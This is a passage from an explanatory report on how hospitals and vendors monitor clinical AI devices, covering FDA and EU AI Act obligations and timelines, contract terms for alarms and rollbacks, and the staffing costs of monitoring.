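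On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals, publish the results on a public dashboard and test selected devices itself. Recruitment runs through March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. The contract does not require hospitals to do any monitoring.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. The guidance recommends ongoing quality monitoring and treats degraded performance and near misses as safety events, even if nobody was hurt. It is voluntary, but accreditation and Medicare's conditions of participation already require hospitals to track harm to patients, whether or not AI was involved.

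European law is stricter, but much of it doesn't apply yet. The Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. As passed in 2024, it requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to run a monitoring system. Hospitals must monitor the AI according to its instructions, keep any logs they control for at least six months and inform the provider of problems. If they have reason to think the AI poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider and the authorities.

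An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses listed separately in the Act. These uses include emergency patient triage, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already in use on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless. Providers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* explains.

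| Rule or programme | Who | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports of deaths and serious injuries | Hospitals and manufacturers | Binding |
| FDA surveillance order (Section 522) | Manufacturers that receive one | Binding |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Manufacturers | Advice |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Hospitals | Advice |
| ECRI's surveillance system | Hospitals that join | Voluntary |
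| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Manufacturers | Binding |
| EU AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Providers and hospitals | Binding |
| EU AI Act, monitoring of medical devices | Providers and hospitals | Binding from 2 August 2028 |

### Dividing the work with the vendor

Where the law leaves gaps, the contract determines who monitors what. A vendor can compare results across many hospitals, so it is best placed to notice a bad update. But it couldn't have found the lactate fault, which came from one laboratory's software. It also usually doesn't know what happened to the patients or whether clinicians read the outputs.

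Stanford HAI advises policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. That would help hospitals with few staff. But vendors have a commercial reason to set lenient alarm limits, so hospitals should be able to see the underlying figures.

Besides version numbers and notice of updates, a contract should cover what happens after an alarm. The vendor should tell every customer about a serious fault within a fixed time, keep the previous version available long enough for the hospital to return to it, and supply the records needed to trace patients. The hospital should be free to suspend the tool without penalty. It also needs its own expert on the product. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming an internal technology owner even for vendor-supplied tools, and some health systems give this job to a member of the IT staff.

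### Cost and staffing

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations assign each model a clinician who knows the care involved, a data scientist and an IT specialist. There seem to be no good published figures for how much time this work takes. If the three together spend eight hours a month on each model, a hospital with 40 models needs 320 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs, not counting time spent investigating serious faults.

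A small hospital with five tools would need only 40 hours a month, but it would still need all three kinds of expertise, and it may have no data scientist. IHI says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

Hospitals can save work by monitoring the parts that models share just once. For example, a single check of the laboratory feed protects every model that uses lactate. Hospitals can also keep an inventory of their tools, review the low-risk ones once a year and retire those that few people use. Small hospitals could share a data scientist or pay a larger hospital to run their monitors.

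ECRI also investigates reports of AI errors from any hospital and shares its findings with whoever sent the report, which gives small hospitals some access to outside experts. Its planned dashboard could show these hospitals how a product performs elsewhere, but they would still have to check their own data feeds. If a hospital can't find anyone to respond to a tool's alarms, it shouldn't use that tool where an error could seriously harm a patient.
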